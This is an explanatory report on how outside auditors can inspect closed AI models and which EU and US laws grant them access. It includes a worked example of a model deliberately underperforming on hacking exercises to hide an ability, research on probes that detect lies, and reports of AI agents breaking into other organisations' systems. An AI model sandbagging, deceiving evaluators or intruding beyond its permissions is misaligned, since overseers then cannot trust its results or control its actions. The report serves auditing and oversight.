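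The three US agencies also recommend that developers "subtly alter" their models' answers to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful for training. Users can see when a request is blocked, but they may not notice an altered answer. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tests a simple version of this defence, in which the developer instructs the model to answer in a different style. It measures the effect on four smaller models trained on the answers and on the original model's accuracy in mathematics, because the defence is of little use to a developer if it also makes answers worse for paying customers.

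Altering answers harms audits more than any other safeguard does. If a developer mistakes an audit for distillation, the auditor may publish results for a version of the model that ordinary customers never see. The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 created the same problem. The agencies also report that Chinese developers already test the quality of the answers they receive to detect countermeasures. If an alteration is too subtle for those tests to detect, an auditor would probably miss it too. Developers could avoid this problem by exempting registered auditors, provided someone checks that the exemption works.

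How well each of these defences works depends on the attacker. *DistillGuard* (2026) evaluates several against a naive attacker, who asks each question once and trains on the unaltered answers. Real campaigns are more sophisticated. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) showed in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that the same defence can count as effective or ineffective depending on how many requests the attacker can make, how much other data it has and which features of the API it can use. They warn that vague assumptions can create a false sense of security when a company relies on a defence to protect its intellectual property or show that it complies with regulation. Before letting a developer impose a restriction on competitors and auditors, a regulator should therefore ask which attacker the restriction is meant to stop and whether that attacker could get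 the same answers from a reseller.

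## What access do auditors need, and can they have it without a copy of the weights?

The American committee tested Microsoft's documents by building prototypes from them. An AI auditor can't test a model this way because no specification covers everything a model should and shouldn't do. The auditor has to examine the model itself, usually through the same API that ordinary customers use and with the same restrictions.

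In 2023 and 2024, researchers began to argue in detail that black-box access was not enough. According to Goyal and colleagues, Bucknall and Trager argued in a 2023 report that the access outsiders need depends on the kind of research they do. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, listed the main methods of testing a model and the access each one requires. They pointed out that black-box tests can miss rare failures because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot won't explain how to make a poison, for example, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. And a developer that knows the test questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

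Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives evidence about the actual system, works regardless of the system's design and makes audits easy to repeat. They accepted that some audits need more, so the two papers are largely compatible. They also wrote that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor gets the same system as everyone else.

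### What each level can show

The table combines the levels of access in *Frontier AI Auditing* with the testing methods that Casper and colleagues list. Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally while it processes text.

| Access | Questions it can help answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: inputs and outputs | Does the model show dangerous abilities in standard tests? Does it treat groups of people differently? | Does it have abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out? |
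| Grey-box: some scores or activations, sometimes fine-tuning | How likely is a particular answer? Does a little extra training reveal a hidden ability? | Which internal processes produce the behaviour? |
| White-box: all the internals | What causes a behaviour? Can the auditor break the safeguards with the strongest known attacks? | Does the company have other, riskier models? |
| Documents, staff and training records | Did the company run the tests it reported and follow its own rules? What did it train the model on? | How does the finished model behave? |

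Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) as white-box access, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* treats its simpler forms as grey-box. A developer can make black-box tests more informative by giving auditors a version of the model that has no filters and has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

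Grey-box access can save an auditor a great deal of sampling. Suppose a dangerous answer consists of three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2% in turn. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, or 1 in 10,000. An auditor who can see the probabilities can calculate this immediately, but one who sees only answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of getting it once. However, the calculation covers only one wording, and a model can usually express the same thing in many ways.

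White-box access adds gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would affect the output. An auditor can use them to search systematically for prompts that defeat the safeguards. Withstanding these attacks is stronger evidence of a model's safety than withstanding attacks made through the API alone.

Some questions concern the company more than the model. An auditor can find out whether the company followed its own procedure before a launch by reading release checklists and interviewing staff. Training records may show that the model was trained on the test questions, which would make its scores misleading. Even full access to one model will not show that the company is using a more dangerous one internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the mistake of overlooking such a model "portfolio blindness".

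*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. A first-level audit takes a few weeks to a few months, relies mainly on black-box access and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. A second-level audit takes months, adds grey-box access and interviews across several departments, and costs $1 million or more. The top two levels involve continuing oversight with white-box access and could cost several million dollars a year. The paper calls these loose estimates and describes only the first level as immediately achievable as of January 2026. At both of the first two levels, auditors have to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

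### What goes wrong with ordinary APIs

Without telling testers, a developer can change a model's weights, its hidden instructions, a filter or the rules that decide which model answers which request. Any of these changes can make earlier test results out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors access to repeat their assessments. Other researchers also can't repeat an audit if the developer has withdrawn the version it covered.

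Rate limits can also slow an audit. At 1,000 requests a day, the 30,000 attempts in the example above would take a month. *Expanding External Access* reports that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week before its release, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they have little time to design new ones or repeat those that fail.

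The auditor may also be testing the wrong model. A company can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which saves computing power but can change some of the model's answers. It can also pass easy requests to a cheaper model. Companies may do either for ordinary commercial reasons, without intending to mislead anyone. But an auditor who tests the full version learns less about the compressed one, and API responses need not identify which version produced them.

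### How much does deeper access help?

Goyal and colleagues compared what auditors gain from more access with what they gain from more data or computing power. They built a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied the probe's size, the amount of information it received about the model, and the number of examples it was given, and recorded how well it performed with each combination.

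The probe was tested on three tasks. The first was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model predicts that 60% of men and 50% of women will repay a loan, for example, the gap is 0.10. The second was to detect substituted answers, where the developer had secretly reported the model's response to a different input. The third was to detect lies told by four large language models.

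The measure of success for the second and third tasks is AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models tested | Gain from more data | Gain from more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
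| Substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Little after about 100 queries per model | From 0.50 with answers only to about 0.69 on average |
| Lies | 4 language models | 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them | 0.13 from the layer nearest the output, then 0.01 or less per layer |

The fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to calculate two reliable averages. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Input/output auditing does work well for this one task.

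That method fails on the substituted answers. Goyal and colleagues chose each substitute to look plausible, so a probe given only the model's final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Activations helped because they retain some information about the input that the final answer lacks.

In the lie-detection task, adding activations helped the probe more than adding many more transcripts. With 100 transcripts and one layer of activations, the probe scored 0.92 on average, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no activations. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. How much access helped also depended on the model. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on tests of Gemma would give auditors of Mistral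 too little access.

These results call for caution. The probe was trained on models that had been told to lie, and may partly have learned to recognise the effects of that instruction. With full access and the most data, its score fell from 0.99 on this kind of lie to an average of 0.67 on others, and more access sometimes made it worse. The trade-off charts also overstate the probe's performance, because they show the best of 64 runs, chosen by their results on the test data. But a human auditor with better methods might do more with the same access. Two of the three tasks used tiny models, and none tested the value of having the weights or training records.

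Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which several teams examined a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data discovered the objective, but a team with only an API did not. This is good evidence that deeper access matters, though it doesn't separate the contribution of the weights from that of the training data.

### A model that may be hiding an ability

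Suppose a developer says that its new model is poor at breaking into computer systems. An auditor gives the model 200 hacking exercises and it completes 10, or 5%. An older model with similar programming skills completed 40%. The new model may really be worse, it may be refusing, or it may be underperforming deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. (The figures in this example are invented.)

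An auditor with access only to outputs can reword the exercises, allow more attempts and ask for a version without filters or refusal training. If the score rises to 45% when the prompts describe the exercises as routine maintenance, the auditor has found the ability and needs no further access. If it stays at 5%, the auditor has learned much less, because a model that can't do the exercises and one that consistently hides its ability would give the same results.

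Reading the model's reasoning may help, since it sometimes includes a stated intention to fail. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, partly because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps.

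Next, the auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model on 50 solved exercises that are not among the 200, then repeats the test. If the score rises from 5% to 40%, the model probably had the ability already, because 50 examples are unlikely to teach so much. To check this, the auditor gives the same training to a third model that is known to be bad at hacking. If that model reaches only 8%, the training alone doesn't explain the result, but if it also reaches 40%, the training may have taught the ability. If the audited model's score stays low, that is reassuring but doesn't prove that the ability is absent, since different training might have brought it out.

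The auditor can then record activations while the model does some exercises normally and fails others on instruction. It trains a probe to tell the two apart and runs it on the original 190 failures. If the probe classifies most of them as deliberate, that supports the fine-tuning result. But a probe trained only on instructed failures might not recognise deliberate failures that the model was not told to make, as the drop to 0.67 suggests. The auditor can also alter the activations and see whether the model's score improves.

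No single method is an established standard for detecting sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an exercise evaluating ten methods. Fine-tuning together with a comparison model seems the most convincing of the steps described here, because it shows the ability in use instead of inferring it from internal signals.

None of the steps requires the auditor to hold the weights. The developer's machines can train the copy, record the activations and alter them on request. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, meaning that an outsider can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. In their list of methods, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the parameters. Still, an auditor with a copy of the weights can work unobserved and doesn't have to trust the developer to carry out each request honestly.

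### Research APIs and work on the premises

A developer can provide most of this access through a research API, an extended version of its normal service:

1. The developer gives named auditors temporary accounts, limited to the operations they need.
2. The auditor sends a prompt and specifies which activations to record, or uploads examples for fine-tuning.
3. The developer's machines do the work and return the activations, or create a fine-tuned copy that the auditor can question.
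4. The developer keeps a log of the requests, and closes the accounts when the audit ends.

The auditor sees far more than a customer does, so the developer risks more. Activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. An auditor could also misuse a version without safeguards, or carelessly leak ways to bypass them. These risks are acceptable for a few vetted auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. They would be much harder to justify for competitors, which could use the activations and gradients to train their own models.

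The developer has to pay for the engineering, the computing and the staff to supervise the work. Much of the technology already exists, and some companies let ordinary customers fine-tune models through an API. Since most evaluators still had only black-box access at the end of 2025, the main obstacle seems to be the developers' reluctance to offer more.

Alternatively, auditors can work at the developer's offices, on computers the developer supplies and monitors. There they can inspect activations, read documents too sensitive to send out, examine training records and question the engineers. No file has to leave the building, but auditors who later visit a competitor might unintentionally reveal what they learned. Companies negotiating mergers handle a similar problem with "clean teams", who see confidential information but take no part in decisions where they could misuse it. A developer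 can also divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything.

Placing auditors on site needs no new technology, though it takes a lot of staff time on both sides. American regulators already place inspectors inside nuclear power plants and the largest financial institutions. Goyal and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 partnership with the consultancy Accenture as a recent example in AI. Being on site doesn't guarantee useful access, as the investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach showed.

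With both methods, the developer may be able to see the auditor's questions. It could then train its next model to answer them correctly, and a later auditor would think a problem was solved when the model had only memorised the answers.

### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. It lets an auditor test a model without seeing the weights, while the developer can't see the test. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designed such a system for public agencies that use a model to help score grant applications. Adapted to an audit of a closed model, it could work like this:

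1. The developer and the auditor agree on the program that will run the test, and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The computer starts the program inside the enclave. The processor issues a report containing the hash and a random number chosen by the auditor, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. Both sides check the report. The signature shows that the enclave is genuine, the hash that it is running the agreed program, and the random number that the report is new.
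4. The developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the questions, both encrypted.
5. The program calculates a hash of the weights, runs the test and releases only the agreed results, with a signature that ties them to that hash.

The auditor gets evidence of which model produced the results. As Bicakci emphasises, this doesn't prove that the results are fair or correct. Running a poor test inside an enclave doesn't improve it. The developer takes the risk that a flaw in the processor or the agreed program will expose the weights, and both sides have to trust the manufacturer. The auditor also loses some freedom, because both sides have to agree on another program before the auditor can follow up an odd result.

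Companies already run language models in enclaves commercially, and Bicakci describes the method as becoming practical. *Frontier AI Auditing* is more cautious about audits, saying that efficiency has to improve significantly before the method suits the most advanced models. Anthropic and AISI have tried it with the non-profit OpenMined, using Nvidia's H100 chips, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Neither source gives a price. *Expanding External Access* adds that all the parties still have to be online at the same time.

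In the hacking example, the auditor could use a research API or an office visit for the exploratory work, where each step depends on the last result. An enclave would be better for the final 200 exercises, since the auditor could keep them secret and reuse them on the next model.

### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then runs a stated test and produces a proof that the committed weights gave the reported answers. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the developer, the auditor or the maker of the chip.

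This method exposes the developer's secrets least, because outsiders see only the result and the proof. It also lets the auditor explore the least, since each proof covers only the operations that the two sides specified in advance. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Researchers have produced such proofs for some neural networks, but Bicakci considers the computation prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. For audits of leading models, this method is still at the research stage, while the first two are available now.

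### Is it the model that customers use?

An honest audit of the right weights can still mislead the public if the company serves customers a different model. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to check this with a statistical signature at its second level of assurance. During the audit, they record how the model responds to a fixed set of prompts, including its scores if they can see them. Later they send the same prompts to the public service from ordinary accounts and compare the responses. The signatures Finlayson and colleagues proposed are one version of this, for APIs that still return enough scores.

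A signature can probably reveal a large change to the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that the limits of such techniques are poorly understood, and that there has been little research on detecting other changes, such as new hidden instructions, different filters or cheaper ways of running the same model. An auditor who finds no difference therefore can't rule out a small one. The auditor also needs accounts that the developer doesn't recognise, and tighter identity checks make these harder to get.

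Enclaves could provide firmer evidence if the developer used them for the public service as well as the audit. Each answer could then come with a signed record of the model that produced it, and anyone could compare the model's hash with the one in the audit report. In Bicakci's design, the record also covers the instructions given to the model, so a change to those would show up too. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle do the same, but the developer would have to produce one for the answers customers receive, because a proof about the audit alone doesn't show which model the public service is running.

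Developers change their systems so often that the audited system may not exactly match the deployed one for long. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each audit state the version and settings it covers, and that its conclusions lapse automatically after a material change. Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding which errors are material, but AI auditors have not yet agreed how much a model's abilities must change before it needs to be tested again.

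## Which laws let outsiders inspect AI models?

Every current method of inspecting an AI model, from using a research API to working in the developer's office, needs the developer's cooperation, and the developer usually decides whether to cooperate and on what terms. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act, a 2024 law, has let one outsider, the European Commission, demand documents about a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) and then access to the model itself. Most other rules on outside inspection rely on a developer's promise, or only require it to report what it has done.

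### What developers have to write down

Article 53 of the Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documents. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can ask to see the first. The second is for companies that want to build the model into their own products, like the travel website that translates hotel reviews. Annexes XI and XII list the minimum contents.

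| Information | For regulators, on request | For companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date and licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Format of inputs and outputs, and how to connect the model to a product | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Training methods and the reasons for the main design choices | Yes | No |
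| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No |
| Detailed methods and results of safety tests | For models with systemic risk | No |

A model carries systemic risk if its abilities or reach could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to keep either set of documents unless the model carries systemic risk.

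The set of documents for companies is the closest the AI Act comes to Microsoft's interoperability information, but it serves a different purpose. Microsoft's licensees used the specifications to build a replacement for one of Microsoft's products. The Act's documents help a company use the developer's model and understand its limits. They give the company no right to the model itself, so Anthropic could have given Windsurf a complete set and still cut off its access. The developer may also protect its trade secrets in these documents, although the annex's list of contents includes the model's size, which OpenAI has treated as secret.

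### From a request for documents to access to the model

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model either to check compliance, when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

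The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, provides that those means can include the weights, the computers that host the model and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access may extend to everything the developer's own employees can use. The access must suit the evaluation's aims, so the Commission could not justify asking for the weights if it only wanted to measure a fairness gap. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

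Suppose the AI Office suspects that a new model is hiding its ability to break into computer systems, as in the example of the 200 hacking exercises. It asks for the developer's own test results, but they do not settle the question, so it decides to evaluate the model. In its decision, the Office might give the developer ten working days to supply a version of the model without refusal training, along with the means to fine-tune a copy and record its activations. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity for this access, so that rate limits do not delay the evaluators.

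The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work, so that the test questions stay secret from the developer. But the same logs help a developer notice if someone is copying the model or misusing a version without safeguards. The regulation allows the Commission to require this only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality demand, and the Commission will have to protect the model by other means while the logs are off.

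*Article 101* sets the maximum fine for a developer that breaks the rules, intentionally or through negligence, at 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. A developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, or for refusing access to the model.

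Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it.

### Experts and confidentiality

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the Scientific Panel. It appointed the panel's 60 specialists in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can also prompt an investigation by warning the AI Office about a model. Such an alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

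When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it has to consider shared ownership, staff or management with any developer, and contracts over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because many of the people who know how to test leading models have worked for a developer. However, the Commission has to decide which ties are too close. Developers can object to a particular expert but cannot veto the appointment.

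Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act, including the Commission and its experts, to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. The procedural regulation extends these duties to outside experts and requires the Commission to check their security arrangements before appointing them.

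A company facing a fine is entitled to see the evidence against it, which may include another company's secrets. The regulation normally lets a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the full documents, but they may not share the contents with the company facing the fine. Any of them who takes a job with that company or another in the same market within three years after the investigation must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. Companies use similar arrangements, called clean teams, in mergers.

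### What the Microsoft trustee lacked

In 2007 the court annulled the powers of Microsoft's monitoring trustee because no law allowed the Commission to hand them to an outsider. Article 92 provides that legal basis for AI models. It allows the Commission to obtain access and to appoint experts, who can examine source code. It also avoids what the court objected to in the trustee's role. The experts act for the Commission, each request for access must state a purpose and a deadline, and neither Article 92 nor the regulation makes the developer pay the experts.

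The regulation may exceed the Commission's powers by letting it order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the law. The Commission wrote the regulation itself, and was supposed to use it to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. A developer could argue, as Microsoft did about the trustee, that the Commission had given itself a power that lawmakers had not granted.

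In other respects the AI Act's power is narrower than the Microsoft remedy. The trustee checked documents that Microsoft's rivals needed to build their own servers, so those rivals benefited directly from good monitoring. An AI developer's competitors cannot request an evaluation under Article 92 for their own use, and Article 78 prevents the Commission from passing on what it finds. A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the Act, but even a successful complaint does not entitle the company to use the model. Independent auditors get access only if the Commission appoints them.

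### Four months of questions

Enforcement began soon after two serious incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' systems. One was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and in the other an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations' systems during testing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Euractiv that the requests were the first use of the new powers and covered security and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Dozens of companies received them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents,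 l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to publicly mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the incidents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

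According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the companies and was still assessing the replies. It had therefore not used Article 92 to gain access to either company's models.

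It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that nobody can buy. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers quoted in October thought the Commission therefore had no authority over the incidents, but people familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that they could still count as a failure to assess risk. The exemption's wording supports the lawyers if the developer never releases the model. Their argument is weaker if the developer already sells a version of the same model, because the tests may then reveal a risk in a product on the market. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the Commission could inspect a chatbot used by millions of people but not a more dangerous model that the developer uses internally.

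Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In the American Microsoft case, dozens of engineers worked on documenting one company's protocols. The Commission can hire outside experts, but its own staff still have to write the access decisions and judge the results.

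Evaluators with access also need to know what to look for. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers largely decide what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Article 92 lets the Commission run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's methods. But if a model completes 40% of a set of hacking exercises, the Commission still needs a standard for deciding whether that is too high. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible without prescribing them. This would help the Commission compare developers, but the Commission would still have to decide where to set the limit.

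### What the code of practice adds

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does ask developers to use them. Signing is voluntary, and developers that have not signed can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused.

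Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been shown to be safe;
- the developer has looked for evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not find any who were suitable.

A developer that relies on either exception must justify doing so in its report to the AI Office. The exceptions are reasonable, but they depend on terms like "similarly safe" and "adequately qualified", and the developer is the first to interpret them. The AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

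The code says evaluators should receive the access their tests need, for example to activations, gradients, the model's reasoning and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. This would give an auditor much of what they need to investigate the suspicious hacking score without a copy of the weights.

The code also covers research after a model's release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for testing, and to publish the criteria for choosing them. They promise not to train models on the evaluators' tests without permission. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test in good faith and follow a responsible procedure for disclosing flaws. Without this promise, a developer could close an auditor's accounts for breaking the same terms of service it uses against distillers.

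These commitments give auditors more than the Act itself does, but developers make them to the regulator. If a signatory turns an auditor away, the auditor can complain to the AI Office but has no right under the code to a place on the list.

The AI Office is now considering a deeper form of access called "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders get access like an employee's to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over a long period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop on the subject in January 2027. The questions include who should grade the evaluators, how to settle disputes over scope and how long a developer may delay publication. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the developers, according to Martino Lena.

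### What researchers can demand from online platforms

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives researchers a more direct route. Under Article 40, they can obtain internal data from large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. The article applies to services that the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

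A researcher first applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose how the research is funded and show that they can keep the data secure. If the coordinator approves the project, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to provide the data, or different data that would serve the same purpose, rather than simply refuse. The rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025.

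Researchers choose the question here, whereas the Commission chooses it under the AI Act. Researchers must also publish their results free of charge, while Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish an evaluation. A similar rule for AI models would let a university test a theory about a model's behaviour without having to persuade the developer or the AI Office that the theory was a priority.

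But the existing rule would be hard to apply to AI models. A platform can export records of what its users saw, remove their names and put the data on a secure computer. An AI auditor usually has to run new experiments on the model, so the developer would have to provide computing power and staff, perhaps for months. A coordinator would also need to know enough about activations and fine-tuning to judge whether a request was proportionate.

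The Commission has shown that it will enforce researchers' rights against platforms. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The right to access public data is simpler than the right to access a platform's internal records.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to tell the public about their safety work. It defines them as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 calculations. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new model, it must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing these risks.

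The law does not require a developer to let outside evaluators in, so a developer can truthfully report that none took part. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The reporting duty still has some value, because a false statement can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million, and a company that uses no evaluators has to say so while its competitors name theirs. The duty works best if customers, insurers or investors care whether a company uses outside evaluators.

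Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to describe their use of outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to follow SB 53 more closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a state office to oversee them.

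| Rule | Who inspects | Does the developer have to give access? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Yes, on request |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators the developer selects | Yes, if it has signed and no exception applies |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers a national regulator has approved | Yes, but only to data from large platforms and search engines |
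| California's SB 53 | Anyone the developer invites | No, it only has to report their role |
| New York's RAISE Act | Anyone the developer invites | No, it only has to report their role |

### Voluntary tests and plans for a federal law

The US government tests models by agreement with their developers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that it had fixed them within one business day. A company that shares a product with skilled testers gets useful help for little effort. But the government cannot use such an agreement to insist on testing when a company expects the results to be embarrassing or to delay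 a launch.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would make some outside scrutiny compulsory. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered it weaker than the leading bill already before Congress. Two provisions of Anthropic's bill gave them particular reason for concern.

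The bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence. That would make it easier for new auditing firms to start work, but also for a developer to choose one that was inexperienced or too friendly. The EU's procedural regulation doesn't require a licence either, but under it the Commission chooses the evaluators and must check their independence.

The government could block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Even a thorough evaluation rarely shows that. For example, finding that a model had hidden its hacking ability would be a good reason to delay its release, but would not prove that anyone was about to use the model for an attack. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

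Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stricter plan in November in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require the leading developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. It would also let the government stop dangerous training runs. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that Anthropic wanted rules to protect it from competition.

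Sacks's objection has some merit because a large company can afford to host evaluators more easily than a small one. But the plan targets the leading developers, and Anthropic would have to open its own offices too. The evaluators' effectiveness would depend more on details that an essay can leave open, such as whether the developer could choose them, limit their questions and edit their findings. If it could, a legal duty to admit them might add little to what OpenAI allowed after the Hugging Face breach.

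## Can a developer refuse disclosure because the information is a trade secret?

Trade secrecy seldom justifies refusing a demand for information under one of these laws. Trade secret law protects a company from people who obtain or use its information wrongfully, and an official acting under a valid statute does neither. A developer can still argue about how the recipient must protect the information and, in the United States, about whether the government has to pay for it.

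### What trade secret law protects against

A trade secret gives its owner much less protection than a patent. A patent owner can stop everyone else from using an invention, including people who thought of it independently, but a rival that discovers a secret training method through its own research may use that method. Trade secret law prohibits wrongful conduct, such as copying files without permission or breaking a confidentiality agreement.

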